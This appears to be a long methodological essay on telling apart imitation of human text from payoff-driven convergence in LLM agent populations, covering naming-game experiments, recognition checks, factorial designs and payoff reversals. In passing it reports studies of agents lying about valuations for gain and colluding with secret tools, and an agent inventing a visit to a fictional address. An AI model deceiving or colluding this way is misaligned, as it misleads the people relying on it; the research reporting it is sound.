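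Suppose, using invented numbers, that imitation would produce central assignment in 60% of groups and the payoffs alone would produce it in 50%. Observing it in one group then favours imitation by a ratio of only 1.2. Now suppose that the agent in charge also opens every task with a "stand-up meeting", which uses up a turn and shares nothing that isn't already in the common log. Imitation might produce this in 20% of groups and the payoffs alone in 0.1%, a ratio of 200. The meeting is much stronger evidence for imitation, even though it is less common than central assignment under either explanation.

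Useless details are a sign of copying in people too. Horner and Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, and the children copied even the steps that visibly did nothing. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans go straight for the reward instead.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office in 2025. Anthropic told it that it was a digital agent and instructed it to make a profit. The agent once announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also wrote that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home in the television series, to sign a contract. Nothing about running a shop rewards these details, and an agent that had not learned from human text could not have produced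 them.

They are strong evidence about the details themselves but weaker evidence about how the agent ran the shop. A language model expresses everything in words learned from people, so a stock phrase may accompany a decision that the model reached by calculation. To be strong evidence about a decision, a human detail has to be part of that decision.

A choice that loses money also isn't necessarily one a person would make. The same agent passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, which few human shopkeepers would do. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and Anthropic suspected that its training as a helpful assistant was the cause. A trait that loses money is evidence of imitation only if people are known to share it, as with a documented human bias, and if training reward is unlikely to have produced it.

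A detail that looks arbitrary may also be easy to reinvent. Wild chimpanzees in Bossou, Guinea, scoop algae from ponds by swivelling a stick with the wrist, which looks like a local custom. In *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*, Bandini and Tennie (2017) floated bread crusts out of reach of 14 zoo chimpanzees that, according to their keepers, had never encountered the technique. Within ten minutes, one female in each of the two groups was scooping with the same wrist movement. Any later animal could have learned by watching, so only the first case in each group counted, and the 14 animals yielded two independent observations. The value of p should therefore be measured, where possible with learners that have never encountered the human version.

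Games in which every solution pays the same are especially useful, because the payoffs cannot determine the choice. Suppose two players who cannot communicate must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. All 100 matching pairs are equally good, yet people tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions of this kind that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with the coordination index,

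CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of players and mⱼ the number who choose option j. The index is the probability that two players picked at random made the same choice.

The models often agreed with one another as much as people did, but for different reasons. They relied more on the order of the options and on central positions, and did worse where people drew on shared culture. The index doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how often members of a group agree. If eight of ten people choose Monday and two choose Friday, the index is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/90, or 0.64. It is the same if eight of ten models choose Wednesday and two choose Monday. Which option the models choose is therefore a better diagnostic trait than how often they agree, provided the experimenter shuffles the options, as Aharon and colleagues did.

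The spread of choices can also help distinguish the two explanations. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) compared how people and models set reserve prices, the lowest bids a seller will accept in an auction. By default, the models kept to a much narrower range than people did. They reproduced much of the human spread only when their prompts included 30 rounds of a real person's decisions and asked them to imitate those decisions. Comparing only averages could miss this difference.

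### What each explanation predicts

With the trait defined, the experimenter can write down what each explanation predicts for a series of changes.

| Change | Imitation predicts | Incentive-driven convergence predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the relevant text from training | The trait becomes rare | The trait persists | The model may no longer understand the task |
| Reverse the payoffs, so that the trait loses points | The trait persists | The trait disappears | The model may have learned from text how people respond to payoffs |
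| Disguise the labels and keep the payoffs | The trait weakens | The trait persists | The model may recognise the situation anyway, or find the new wording confusing |
| Change the model family | The trait varies with the training text | Every competent family shows the trait | Most families share much of their text |
| Let a text-free agent play | The trait is rare, especially its arbitrary details | The trait appears | The agent may have had too little training to find it |

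"Weakens" and "persists" need numerical thresholds, set before the experiment. The experimenter might write that a fall of at least 30 percentage points supports imitation, a fall of less than 10 supports incentives, and anything in between is undecided. Taillandier and colleagues say that a pattern should hold across random seeds, paraphrased prompts and different models before researchers use it, even just to explore hypotheses. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) similarly checks whether the effect of a change stays stable across models and wordings.

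No single change in the table can settle which explanation is right. If the agents stop appointing a manager when doing so lowers their payoffs, a fixed script cannot be the whole explanation. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a response to a changed incentive shows only that the model is sensitive to the incentive, not how the model represents it internally. Agreement between model families is even weaker evidence, because both explanations predict it when the families learned from much the same web pages. It becomes informative when the families' training text differs in a known way.

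### Measuring both causes at once

The two-by-two experiment sketched earlier for pricing can also be used to study central assignment, in which one agent hands out the work. It compares matched models trained with and without accounts of managed teams, each under payoffs that penalise duplicated work and payoffs that do not. The invented figures below give the percentage of groups that use central assignment.

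| Condition | Additive case | Interaction case |
|---|---|---|
| Text and incentive | 60% | 60% |
| Text only | 40% | 10% |
| Incentive only | 25% | 8% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |

In the additive case, the text raises the rate by 35 percentage points whether the incentive is present (60 − 25) or absent (40 − 5). The incentive raises it by 20 points both with the text (60 − 40) and without it (25 − 5). The interaction, which is the amount by which one cause's effect changes when the other is present, is therefore 60 − 40 − 25 + 5 = 0.

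In the interaction case, the incentive adds 50 points when the model has the text and only 3 when it does not, a difference of 60 − 10 − 8 + 5 = 47 points. The average effects, 28.5 points for the text and 26.5 for the incentive, would be badly misleading here because neither cause has much effect alone.

The text may have supplied the behaviour, which the incentive then led the agents to use, or it may have supplied something more general, such as an understanding of what a penalty for duplicated work means. The experimenter can check by giving the models without the text another task with the same penalty, in which the best response does not involve a manager. If they respond normally, they probably lacked the behaviour rather than an understanding of the penalty. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly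 warns that a statistical interaction does not point to any particular biological mechanism.

Whether an interaction exists at all can depend on the scale. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the additive formula used above and a ratio version,

(p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

where p₁₁ is the rate with both causes, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with one cause each, and p₀₀ is the rate with neither. A value of 1 means no interaction. The additive case gives 0.3, an apparently strong negative interaction. On this scale the text multiplies the rate by 8 and the incentive multiplies it by 5, so "no interaction" would require a combined rate of 200%. Percentage points make more sense for these figures. The interaction case gives 3.75, so its interaction is positive on both scales and the conclusion is safer. The experimenter should choose the scale before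 seeing the data, since otherwise it is easy to pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

Chance adds further uncertainty. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the standard error of a rate p is √(p(1 − p)/100). That is 4.9 points for a rate of 60% or 40%, 4.3 for 25% and 2.2 for 5%. The interaction combines all four errors:

√(4.9² + 4.9² + 4.3² + 2.2²) ≈ 8.5 points

A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, or 17 points. The average effects of text and incentive have half the error, so their intervals extend about 8 points. In the additive case, 400 runs in total would be enough to establish both effects, but the interaction could lie anywhere from −17 to +17 points. Measuring it as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many runs. Walter and Belo note that clinical trials of this design are often too small to detect interactions. In the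 interaction case, the estimate is 47 points, with an interval of about 13 points on either side, so it is clearly above zero.

These intervals rely on the normal approximation, which *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against for samples of this size. The approximation is least accurate for rates near 0% or 100%. For 5 groups out of 100, it gives an interval from 0.7% to 9.3%, while the Wilson method, which handles small rates better, gives 2.2% to 11.2%.

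The calculation also treats each run as one observation, because agents in the same run influence one another. Muralidharan and colleagues recorded about 2,400 contributions for each model in each condition, but these came from only ten runs, so they grouped their standard errors by run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that grouping can make standard errors more than three times as large, and a threefold increase is what one would expect from using a ninth of the data. Two models trained on the same text can also differ by chance. A hundred runs of one matched pair measure the difference between those two models, but attributing that difference to the missing text is safer with several pairs.

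### Where the biological analogy breaks down

In Sober and Steel's model, two species either share an ancestor or do not, and neither is the source of the other. Here people are the source, because they wrote the text the language model learned from. The basic ratio still applies, but its numerator becomes the probability that the language model shows the trait given that people do and that it copies them. The denominator is still p, but the same payoffs may have acted on both people and the language model, so the experimenter must estimate p under those payoffs. The part of the formula that depends on time since the common ancestor has no clear counterpart, so the experimenter can use this reasoning to rank traits more reliably than to quantify the evidence.

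Research on ape culture offers a closer parallel, because there too one party may have copied the other. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, argue that apes mostly reinvent each technique for themselves, prompted by seeing where others are active. They illustrate this with two versions of the telephone game. When players whisper a sentence along a chain, it soon becomes unrecognisable. When each player instead only taps the next on the shoulder, and a separate helper whispers the original sentence to the tapped player, it stays almost intact, even though the players do not copy it from one another. Close similarity therefore does not prove copying, and agents that behave identically may each have worked out the same answer.

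Felsenstein's contrasts and the congruence test cannot be applied directly to AI models because both need a branching tree, and training histories do not form one. A model may learn from thousands of unrelated sources, from a teacher model in another family and from web pages that other models wrote. Felsenstein's warning against counting relatives as independent observations still applies, since ten models trained on much the same web text may provide little more evidence than one.

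A model can also reason its way to a behaviour at the moment of acting, whereas an animal cannot grow a fin when it needs one. Felsenstein made an exception for traits that respond almost at once to current conditions, and a freshly calculated choice might qualify, though visible reasoning is not enough to show that it does. When Aharon and colleagues had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B reason more, its coordination did not improve, and its longer explanations often ended in an arbitrary rule such as taking the first option in a shuffled list.

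The naive-learner test holds up best, but it supports only a limited conclusion. If an agent trained without human text develops central assignment under the same payoffs, human text is not necessary for that trait. The language model may still have copied it, just as a chimpanzee could in principle copy a technique it could have invented. To find out whether this model depends on the text, the experimenter has to train a matched model without it, an option that researchers studying apes or people do not have.

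## Testing whether agents recognise the game: the naming-game dispute

Few research groups can train matched models with and without a class of text, so most rely on evidence that is easier to get. A common method is the recognition check, which tests whether a model can identify the published game or experiment it has been placed in. A model that recognises the game may be repeating a published result instead of responding to its situation. The most detailed argument over this method concerns the naming game, in which a population settles on a shared word without anyone choosing it for the group.

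### How the naming game works

Luc Steels studied an early version of the game in 1995, and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues reduced it to a few rules in 2006. The agents need a shared name for an object. Each keeps a list of possible names, which is empty at the start, and the program repeats these steps:

1. It picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and passes it to the hearer.
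3. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If not, the hearer adds the name to its list.

Suppose the speaker has "bol" and "tik", the hearer has "tik" and "mup", and the speaker picks "tik". Both now keep only "tik" and will use it with their next partners. Agents invent many names at first, then some names spread and displace others until one remains. No agent has to see the whole population or prefer any name. In 2015 Damon Centola and Baronchelli found that people playing a similar game in a laboratory also came to share a name.

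### The 2025 experiment

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced the rule-following agents with language models. The program repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population of 24 in most runs, and both simultaneously chose a letter from the same list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed an agent its last five rounds, including both players' letters, the payoffs and its score. It described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and did not mention a population or changing partners. The researchers shuffled the list for every choice so that agents could not agree by taking the first letter.

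They ran populations of Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four reached a shared letter, three of them within 15 population rounds. Llama-2-70B, the oldest model, took longer. (In later work the team defines a population round as one pairing per agent, or 24 pairings here.) Agents also reached agreement in populations of up to 200 and with a list of all 26 letters.

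The other two findings come mainly from a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. The figures below are from the supplement to the preprint *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024).

| Model | Single agents choosing M in their first round | Runs ending in agreement on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
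| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 in 48 | 1 in 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 in 24 | 0 in 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 in 24 | 5 in 24 |
| Llama-2-70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 in 24 | 11 in 24 |

The second finding, collective bias, comes from comparing the first two columns of figures. Agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, yet most populations ended on M. The result is clear for the three Llama models but weak for Claude, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

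Collective bias appears only when agents interact. Ashery and colleagues traced it to how agents respond to their history. A Llama-3.1-70B agent that has played Q against M and then M against Q would choose Q next 45% of the time. If the letters are swapped, so that the agent has played M against Q and then Q against M, it would choose M next 85% of the time. An agent with no preference between the letters would have the same figure in both cases. The difference favours M, and each success with M makes agents more likely to use it again.

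The third finding is that enough committed agents can tip a whole population from one letter to another. The researchers filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. A Llama-3-70B population switched away from Q with a single committed agent in 48, or 2%, while a Llama-2-70B population switched away from M only with a committed majority of 67%. In a 2018 experiment with people, Centola and colleagues put the threshold at about 25%.

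### Two objections

Barrie and Törnberg objected first to the list-cutting rule, which is step 3 of the naming game. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues defended the rule as a standard part of the game. They added that it treats every word alike and so cannot explain why M beats Q.

Later evidence suggests that agreement does not depend on the rule. When Llama-3.1-70B could choose either letter after a success, it still repeated the successful one 99.4% of the time. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, then ran populations whose agents deleted only the oldest round when their memory was full, and almost all of them agreed too. The first objection therefore explains little of the agreement, at least in games with two words.

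The second objection, that the models may be repeating what they have read, is harder to answer. To test whether models know about coordination games, in which players gain by making the same choice, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 of them the rules of the game, without any history of play, and put three questions to each model ten times:

- Does the setup resemble an existing model or theory in social science?
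- What is the best move after a success?
- How will the game converge globally?

GPT-4.1 coded the 140 answers, and the researchers checked its coding by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the game would end. In the example Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 mentioned coordination games and the study of social conventions but not the naming game.

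The check has two weaknesses. Its third question assumes that the game will converge, so a model can answer it correctly by accepting that assumption. It also covered only two of the four models in the experiment, Llama-3-70B and a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The check is still good evidence that language models can describe this type of game and its best reply from the instructions alone.

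### What the reply established

Ashery and colleagues replaced the third question with one about whether the opponent was a single player or a population. They tested eight models five times each, and all 40 answers described a single opponent. They concluded that the models were probably not drawing on research about the naming game, most of which concerns large populations. This is a fair argument against recall of that research, but the models could still have drawn on knowledge of ordinary coordination games, which textbooks usually describe with two players. The agents may also have revised their view during play. The *Reply* mentions that some people in the 2015 laboratory experiment guessed at some point that their partner had changed.

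The reply's main argument is that the models' advice would prevent a population from agreeing. GPT-4.1 predicted that rational players would "lock in" to the first choice that worked. If 13 of 24 agents lock in to Q and 11 to M, and none ever changes, the population stays split.

A more flexible rule, in which agents repeat a letter after a success and take their partner's letter after a failure, also fails to produce agreement. When a Q-user meets an M-user, they swap letters, so there are still 13 agents on Q and 11 on M. Llama-3.1-70B followed this rule closely in its second round, when it switched after 97.3% of failures. Apart from rare slips, its populations can have reached agreement only because agents later took more than the last result into account. Choosing the letter that recent partners have used most often would work, since it enlarges any early lead. But a model could have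 learned that habit from text about fitting in or worked it out from the payoffs.

The tipping experiments similarly rule out a memorised sequence of moves, but not general knowledge of how to coordinate. A model replaying a fixed script would not have responded to the committed agents, but these models did. However, a model that had learned only that matching its partner is rewarded would also change letters once enough partners used the other one.

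Ashery and colleagues also pointed to Llama-3.1-70B populations that abandoned an agreed letter, Q, with no committed agents present. The researchers had installed that agreement by filling the agents' memories. In the 40 runs that started from empty memories, this model never settled on Q. The switch is still hard to explain as recall of good strategy, and the payoffs do not explain it either, because an agent that leaves a letter everyone agrees on will lose points.

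Neither incentives nor imitation explains collective bias, because the payoffs are the same for Q and M, and people have no known habit of preferring M in such games. The preference comes from how a particular model reacts to a particular history. That reaction could be a side effect of the model's training text, but it is not imitation in the sense of copying what people do.

The preprint also reports a test of the Llama-3.1-70B base model, before any fine-tuning. The researchers gave it two random six-character strings that it initially chose about equally often. After succeeding with one string, it repeated that string 69% of the time, but after succeeding with the other, it did so only 47% of the time. The fine-tuned version, playing with Q and M, repeated its letter about 99% of the time. If reading about coordination games were enough to produce this habit, the base model should have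 shown it more strongly. The comparison is rough because the words differed and base models often follow instructions poorly. Fine-tuning may also have enabled the model to use something it had already read.

### Does recognition drive behaviour?

The *Reply* also argues more generally that a model may recognise a game and still act only on what the prompt states. Evidence from other experiments mostly supports this. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran 12 models through five well-known games and asked them separately whether they recognised each one. Their answers did not predict how they played. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, GPT-4o correctly identified what to do in one scene but then failed to do it during play.

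A model's report of its own knowledge can also be wrong. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models about Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, and GPT-4.1 confidently described a different game with its own deck of cards. With a plain yes-or-no question, the researchers would have counted this as recognition. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may have absorbed a pattern of play from text without being able to name its source.

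Recognition seems to matter in some cases. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an experiment on social balance, the theory that groups of three settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The original prompts listed who was friends with whom, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. About 61% of the groups ended up balanced. In a redesigned version, agents had varied profiles and had to infer friendships from conversation, and the share fell to 34%. Recognition cannot account for the whole difference, because introducing varied profiles lowered the share by 14 points and the agents also had less information to act on. But citing a theory while choosing is better evidence that knowledge of it affected the choice than being able to name it when asked.

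Recognition is likely to be common. The same team showed six recent models the instructions from 576 simulation studies, and the models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. For strategic games and social dilemmas, the rate was about 84%. An earlier pilot with older models found a rate of 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the choice of studies.

A recognition check is therefore most useful as a warning. If a model recognises the game, the experimenter cannot assume that its behaviour is new, but a model that doesn't recognise the game may still be using knowledge of it. The questions should be neutral and put to a separate copy of the model, because asking during play can change the play. Asking for details that only someone familiar with the experiment would know, such as its usual result, helps to catch confident guesses. Bin Tareaf's design also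 includes a condition that names the game in the prompt. If naming it changes the behaviour, knowledge of the game can influence play. If nothing changes, the model may already have been using that knowledge or may be ignoring it.

### Disguised and invented games

Experimenters can also try to prevent agents from recognising the game. Ashery and colleagues repeated their game with random strings in place of letters, and with the instructions rewritten as a story and as bullet points. Collective bias appeared in every version. Random strings help remove preferences for familiar options. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly preferred A from the first round, and the population settled on it.

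Barrie and Törnberg point out that new symbols do not hide the structure of the game. Two players who gain by matching are in a coordination game whether they choose between letters, strings or invented characters. Changing the story and the actions as well may hide more, but any change in behaviour could then come from the agents being confused rather than from their failing to recognise the game.

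Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have read about. They acknowledge that researchers would then have to devise a new model of human behaviour worth studying, and show that it is correct, before comparing language models with it. An invented game may also be only partly new. If it combines familiar parts, such as a shared pot or a threat of punishment, a model can apply what it has read about those. Once researchers publish the game, later models may train on it.

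A less demanding option is to choose a familiar game with no published answer for agents to repeat. Ashery and colleagues say they chose the naming game for this reason, since the research does not specify which word should win. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. In informal tests in early 2024, most models gave existing research as the basis for their choices in that game. In the naming game, agents cannot take the winning word from published results, but they could still be reproducing the field's best-known result, which is that the population reaches agreement. Paying agents to mismatch would test that result more directly, by changing the incentives.

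### Rule-following agents as a baseline

A pattern that also appears in a simulation of simple rule-followers can arise without reasoning or knowledge of the research. Ashery and colleagues compared their populations of AI agents with 10,000 runs of one such simulation, the minimal naming game, and found similar curves of rising agreement. But rule-followers with no built-in preference settle on each word equally often, so the simulation does not reproduce the agents' collective bias, which needs further explanation.

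Another baseline comes from *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), which describes neural networks that develop shared names by communicating with one another. After an average of 100,000 interactions per agent, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 communicated successfully in 99%, 97% and 96% of cases. Conventions can therefore form among agents that have never read about them. Language models reach agreement after far fewer interactions, and what they learned in training may account for some of that speed.

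Bin Tareaf's study shows how such a comparison can mislead. It used 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five rounds, much like the 2025 experiment, and ten of the 12 models formed conventions. Six of those ten did so after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement, whereas the minimal naming game took a median of 2,076 interactions. Five of the six had complete records, which show that the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were retrieving a known result rather than negotiating.

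That conclusion was wrong. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable answer with the first name on the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the five models took between 75 and 129 interactions to agree, and they still settled on the same name as before. Some of the instant agreement had come from the list, and the rest from a preference for that name. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long as before. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this error does not affect their result.

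Even with shuffled lists, the models were 2 to 28 times faster than the minimal naming game. This gap does not measure how much they knew, because the two games differed. In the minimal game one agent speaks and the other listens, whereas the language models chose at the same time from a fixed list and saw their scores. A baseline with those features might be faster or slower. The experimenter should therefore compare the language model with several simple rules that receive the same information, including one that copies the most common recent choice.

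Tipping points also help test for imitation, because models could repeat the published human range of 21% to 25%. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven models, and none fell within that range. Two changed at 20% and five needed 30% or more. Together with the spread from 0% to 67% in the 2025 experiment, this is evidence against models reproducing the published result. They could still be using general knowledge of coordination, which would not imply a particular threshold.

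### Testing each agent alone

To show that an effect comes from the population, an experimenter has to know what the agents do alone. Flint and colleagues tested four models on 11 pairs of words and found that interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. A single Llama-3.1-70B agent preferred "straight" to "gay", for instance, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", agents of all four models made nearly the same choices at first, yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". If the models were repeating a common human convention, their populations should have settled on the same word.

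An agent's first choice is not enough to establish what it does alone, because it leaves out how the agent reacts to experience. Flint and colleagues therefore gave each model every history that an agent could have. With two words and up to five remembered rounds, there are (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 of these. They recorded the probability of each word after each history and simulated populations from the results, which closely matched runs with live models. For very large populations they used the equation

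dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

where xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i moves to history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term removes agents that leave history k and the second adds those that arrive.

All the quantities in this equation come from testing agents one at a time. Collective bias is a real population-level effect, since no agent shows it at the start, but it follows from single-agent reactions that an experimenter can measure. Whether the agents are imitating human text or responding to incentives therefore depends on what produces those reactions, which simulating the population cannot show. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the same recorded probabilities to study agents that meet only their neighbours in a network, so it leaves the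 same uncertainty about where the reactions came from.

Population size also affects what the experiment measures. In small groups, early luck can decide which word wins. In large groups luck averages out, so the outcome becomes predictable above the threshold mentioned earlier. A predictable outcome does not meet Anagnou and Salge's proposed definition of a norm. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) addresses the related question of whether agreement in GPT-4o populations reflects reasoning, bias or random sampling. An experimenter cannot tell which from one run of a single population.

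### The experiment with 1,000 agents

The largest of the live experiments appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026. Its preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes agents that each hold one of two meaningless opinions. The program picks one agent at a time, shows it everyone else's current opinion and asks it to choose again. According to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, earned nothing for agreeing and were not prompted to follow the majority.

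Most models followed it anyway. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With β = 0, the agent chooses at random. With β = 2 and a 60–40 split, m is 0.2 and the agent joins the larger side 69% of the time. Physicists use the same formula for atoms that align in a magnet. It predicts that a group will reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

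In most models β fell as groups grew, which limits the size of a group that can agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could coordinate in groups of 1,000, the largest size they tried. The GPT-4 Turbo figure is uncertain because they timed only one run of that size.

This experiment bears on the naming-game dispute but does not resolve it. No payoff favoured agreement, so incentives in the prompt cannot explain why the agents converged. Their tendency to side with a visible majority must have come from training, whether from human text, fine-tuning or both. The same tendency might help explain the naming game, but agents there see only their own recent partners and earn points for matching. The prompt's list of everyone's opinions also closely resembles classic conformity experiments,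 so the agents in this experiment may also have recognised the setup.

The follow-ups have narrowed the dispute. The list-cutting rule no longer looks like a serious explanation for agreement, and memorisation of an outcome cannot easily explain why conventions and tipping points vary so much between models. Barrie and Törnberg's broader claim, that models bring knowledge of coordination from their training text, remains plausible and largely untested. They consider the problem intractable without strict control over that text, which no naming-game study has had so far.

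## Changing the incentives and holding the model fixed

Outsiders can repeatedly change the payoffs in a commercial model's prompt and measure whether its behaviour changes with them, even though they cannot change its training data.

### Graded payoffs and a reversal

In the earlier invented example, one of six programming agents starts assigning the work. The experimenter keeps the model version, sampling settings, roles and prompt wording fixed and changes only the point penalties. The group loses 0, 2, 5 or 10 points for duplicated work, depending on the condition. In the reversal, duplicated work carries no penalty and the group loses 5 points for every assignment, so the familiar human arrangement of having a manager is now penalised. Every prompt lists both penalties, with the unused one set to zero, to keep the wording the same. Central assignment should become more common as the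 penalty for duplication rises, and disappear in the reversal, if the incentive causes it. If the agents are imitating a fixed habit, its frequency should change little.

Changing an incentive in steps is useful because the experimenter can calculate where a payoff maximiser would switch. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had pairs of agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the value each claimed to place on them. Misstating that value carried a penalty of 0, 80 or 250. At 80, lying broke even for the pairs with the most unequal values, and at 250 it always left the liar worse off. Five models trained to reason through a problem before answering lied less as the penalty rose. A Llama model without this training hardly changed how often it lied. Its behaviour could be a fixed habit, or it may have failed to work out what the penalty meant.

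*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated at much the same rate when the payoffs within a game changed. Either a copied human habit or a trained disposition to cooperate would produce this result.

Raising a player's payoff for one option can change the other player's predicted behaviour instead of their own. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a game in which Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. In units of a base prize, Row earns k for Top and Left, 2 for Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 2 when Row earns 1, and 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so each must leave the other indifferent. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal at p = 1/2, whatever the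 value of k. By the same reasoning, Column must play Left with probability 1/k. Raising k should therefore change how often Column plays Left, but not how often Row plays Top.

Six models playing Row with reasoning switched on did respond to their own prize. With k at 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% that Goeree and Holt found among people. The match could come from imitation, but simple arithmetic gives the same answer. Against an opponent who chooses at random, Top earns (k + 1)/2 and Bottom earns 1.5, so Top is better when k is 4 or 8, and the two tie when k is 2. In the tie, the models nearly always took whichever option came first in the prompt. Foster could detect this only by rotating the order and the letters, because the average was close to 50% and would otherwise have looked like equilibrium play.

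An experimenter also needs a placebo, a change in the numbers that should have no effect. Multiplying every payoff by the same constant leaves a game's incentives intact. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) scaled the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They ran 10,000 ten-round games with five models, using multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Across these scales, cooperation ranged from 37.1% to 45.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 27.4% to 91.0% for Grok 4.20. A model that reacts to new numbers may therefore not be reacting to new incentives. A real change in incentives should have a clearly larger effect than the placebo has in the same model. People's cooperation also shifts somewhat with the size of the stakes, so a placebo effect is consistent with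 imitation but does not establish it.

Researchers also need to check whether higher payoff numbers are better or worse for the agent. Han and colleagues stated their payoffs as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts they inherited asked agents to maximise a reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) prints the same table with 10 as the best payoff. Under that reading, the option it labels cooperation always gives the individual a higher payoff, so a selfish agent would look cooperative.

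### Role identity against payoffs

Reversing the incentives is most informative when the prompt also gives the agent an identity that favours the action with the lower payoff. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, everyone acting for the environment was an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for industry to pollute and nobody to intervene.

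The experiment crossed two factors. Agents either received a short description of their role's motives or were identified only by number, and they either saw the payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions or had to infer them from a story. The models were Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with five runs per scenario. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in an equilibrium when agents could see the payoffs.

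| Model | Polluting pays, with roles | Polluting pays, no roles | Green action pays, with roles | Green action pays, no roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93.2% |

Assigned roles outweighed incentives in the 12 polluting scenarios. No group reached the equilibrium when agents had role descriptions and could see the full payoff table. Without role descriptions but with the payoffs hidden, groups reached it at most 6.7% of the time. Only the Qwen models reached it in most runs, and only when the researchers removed the roles and showed the payoffs.

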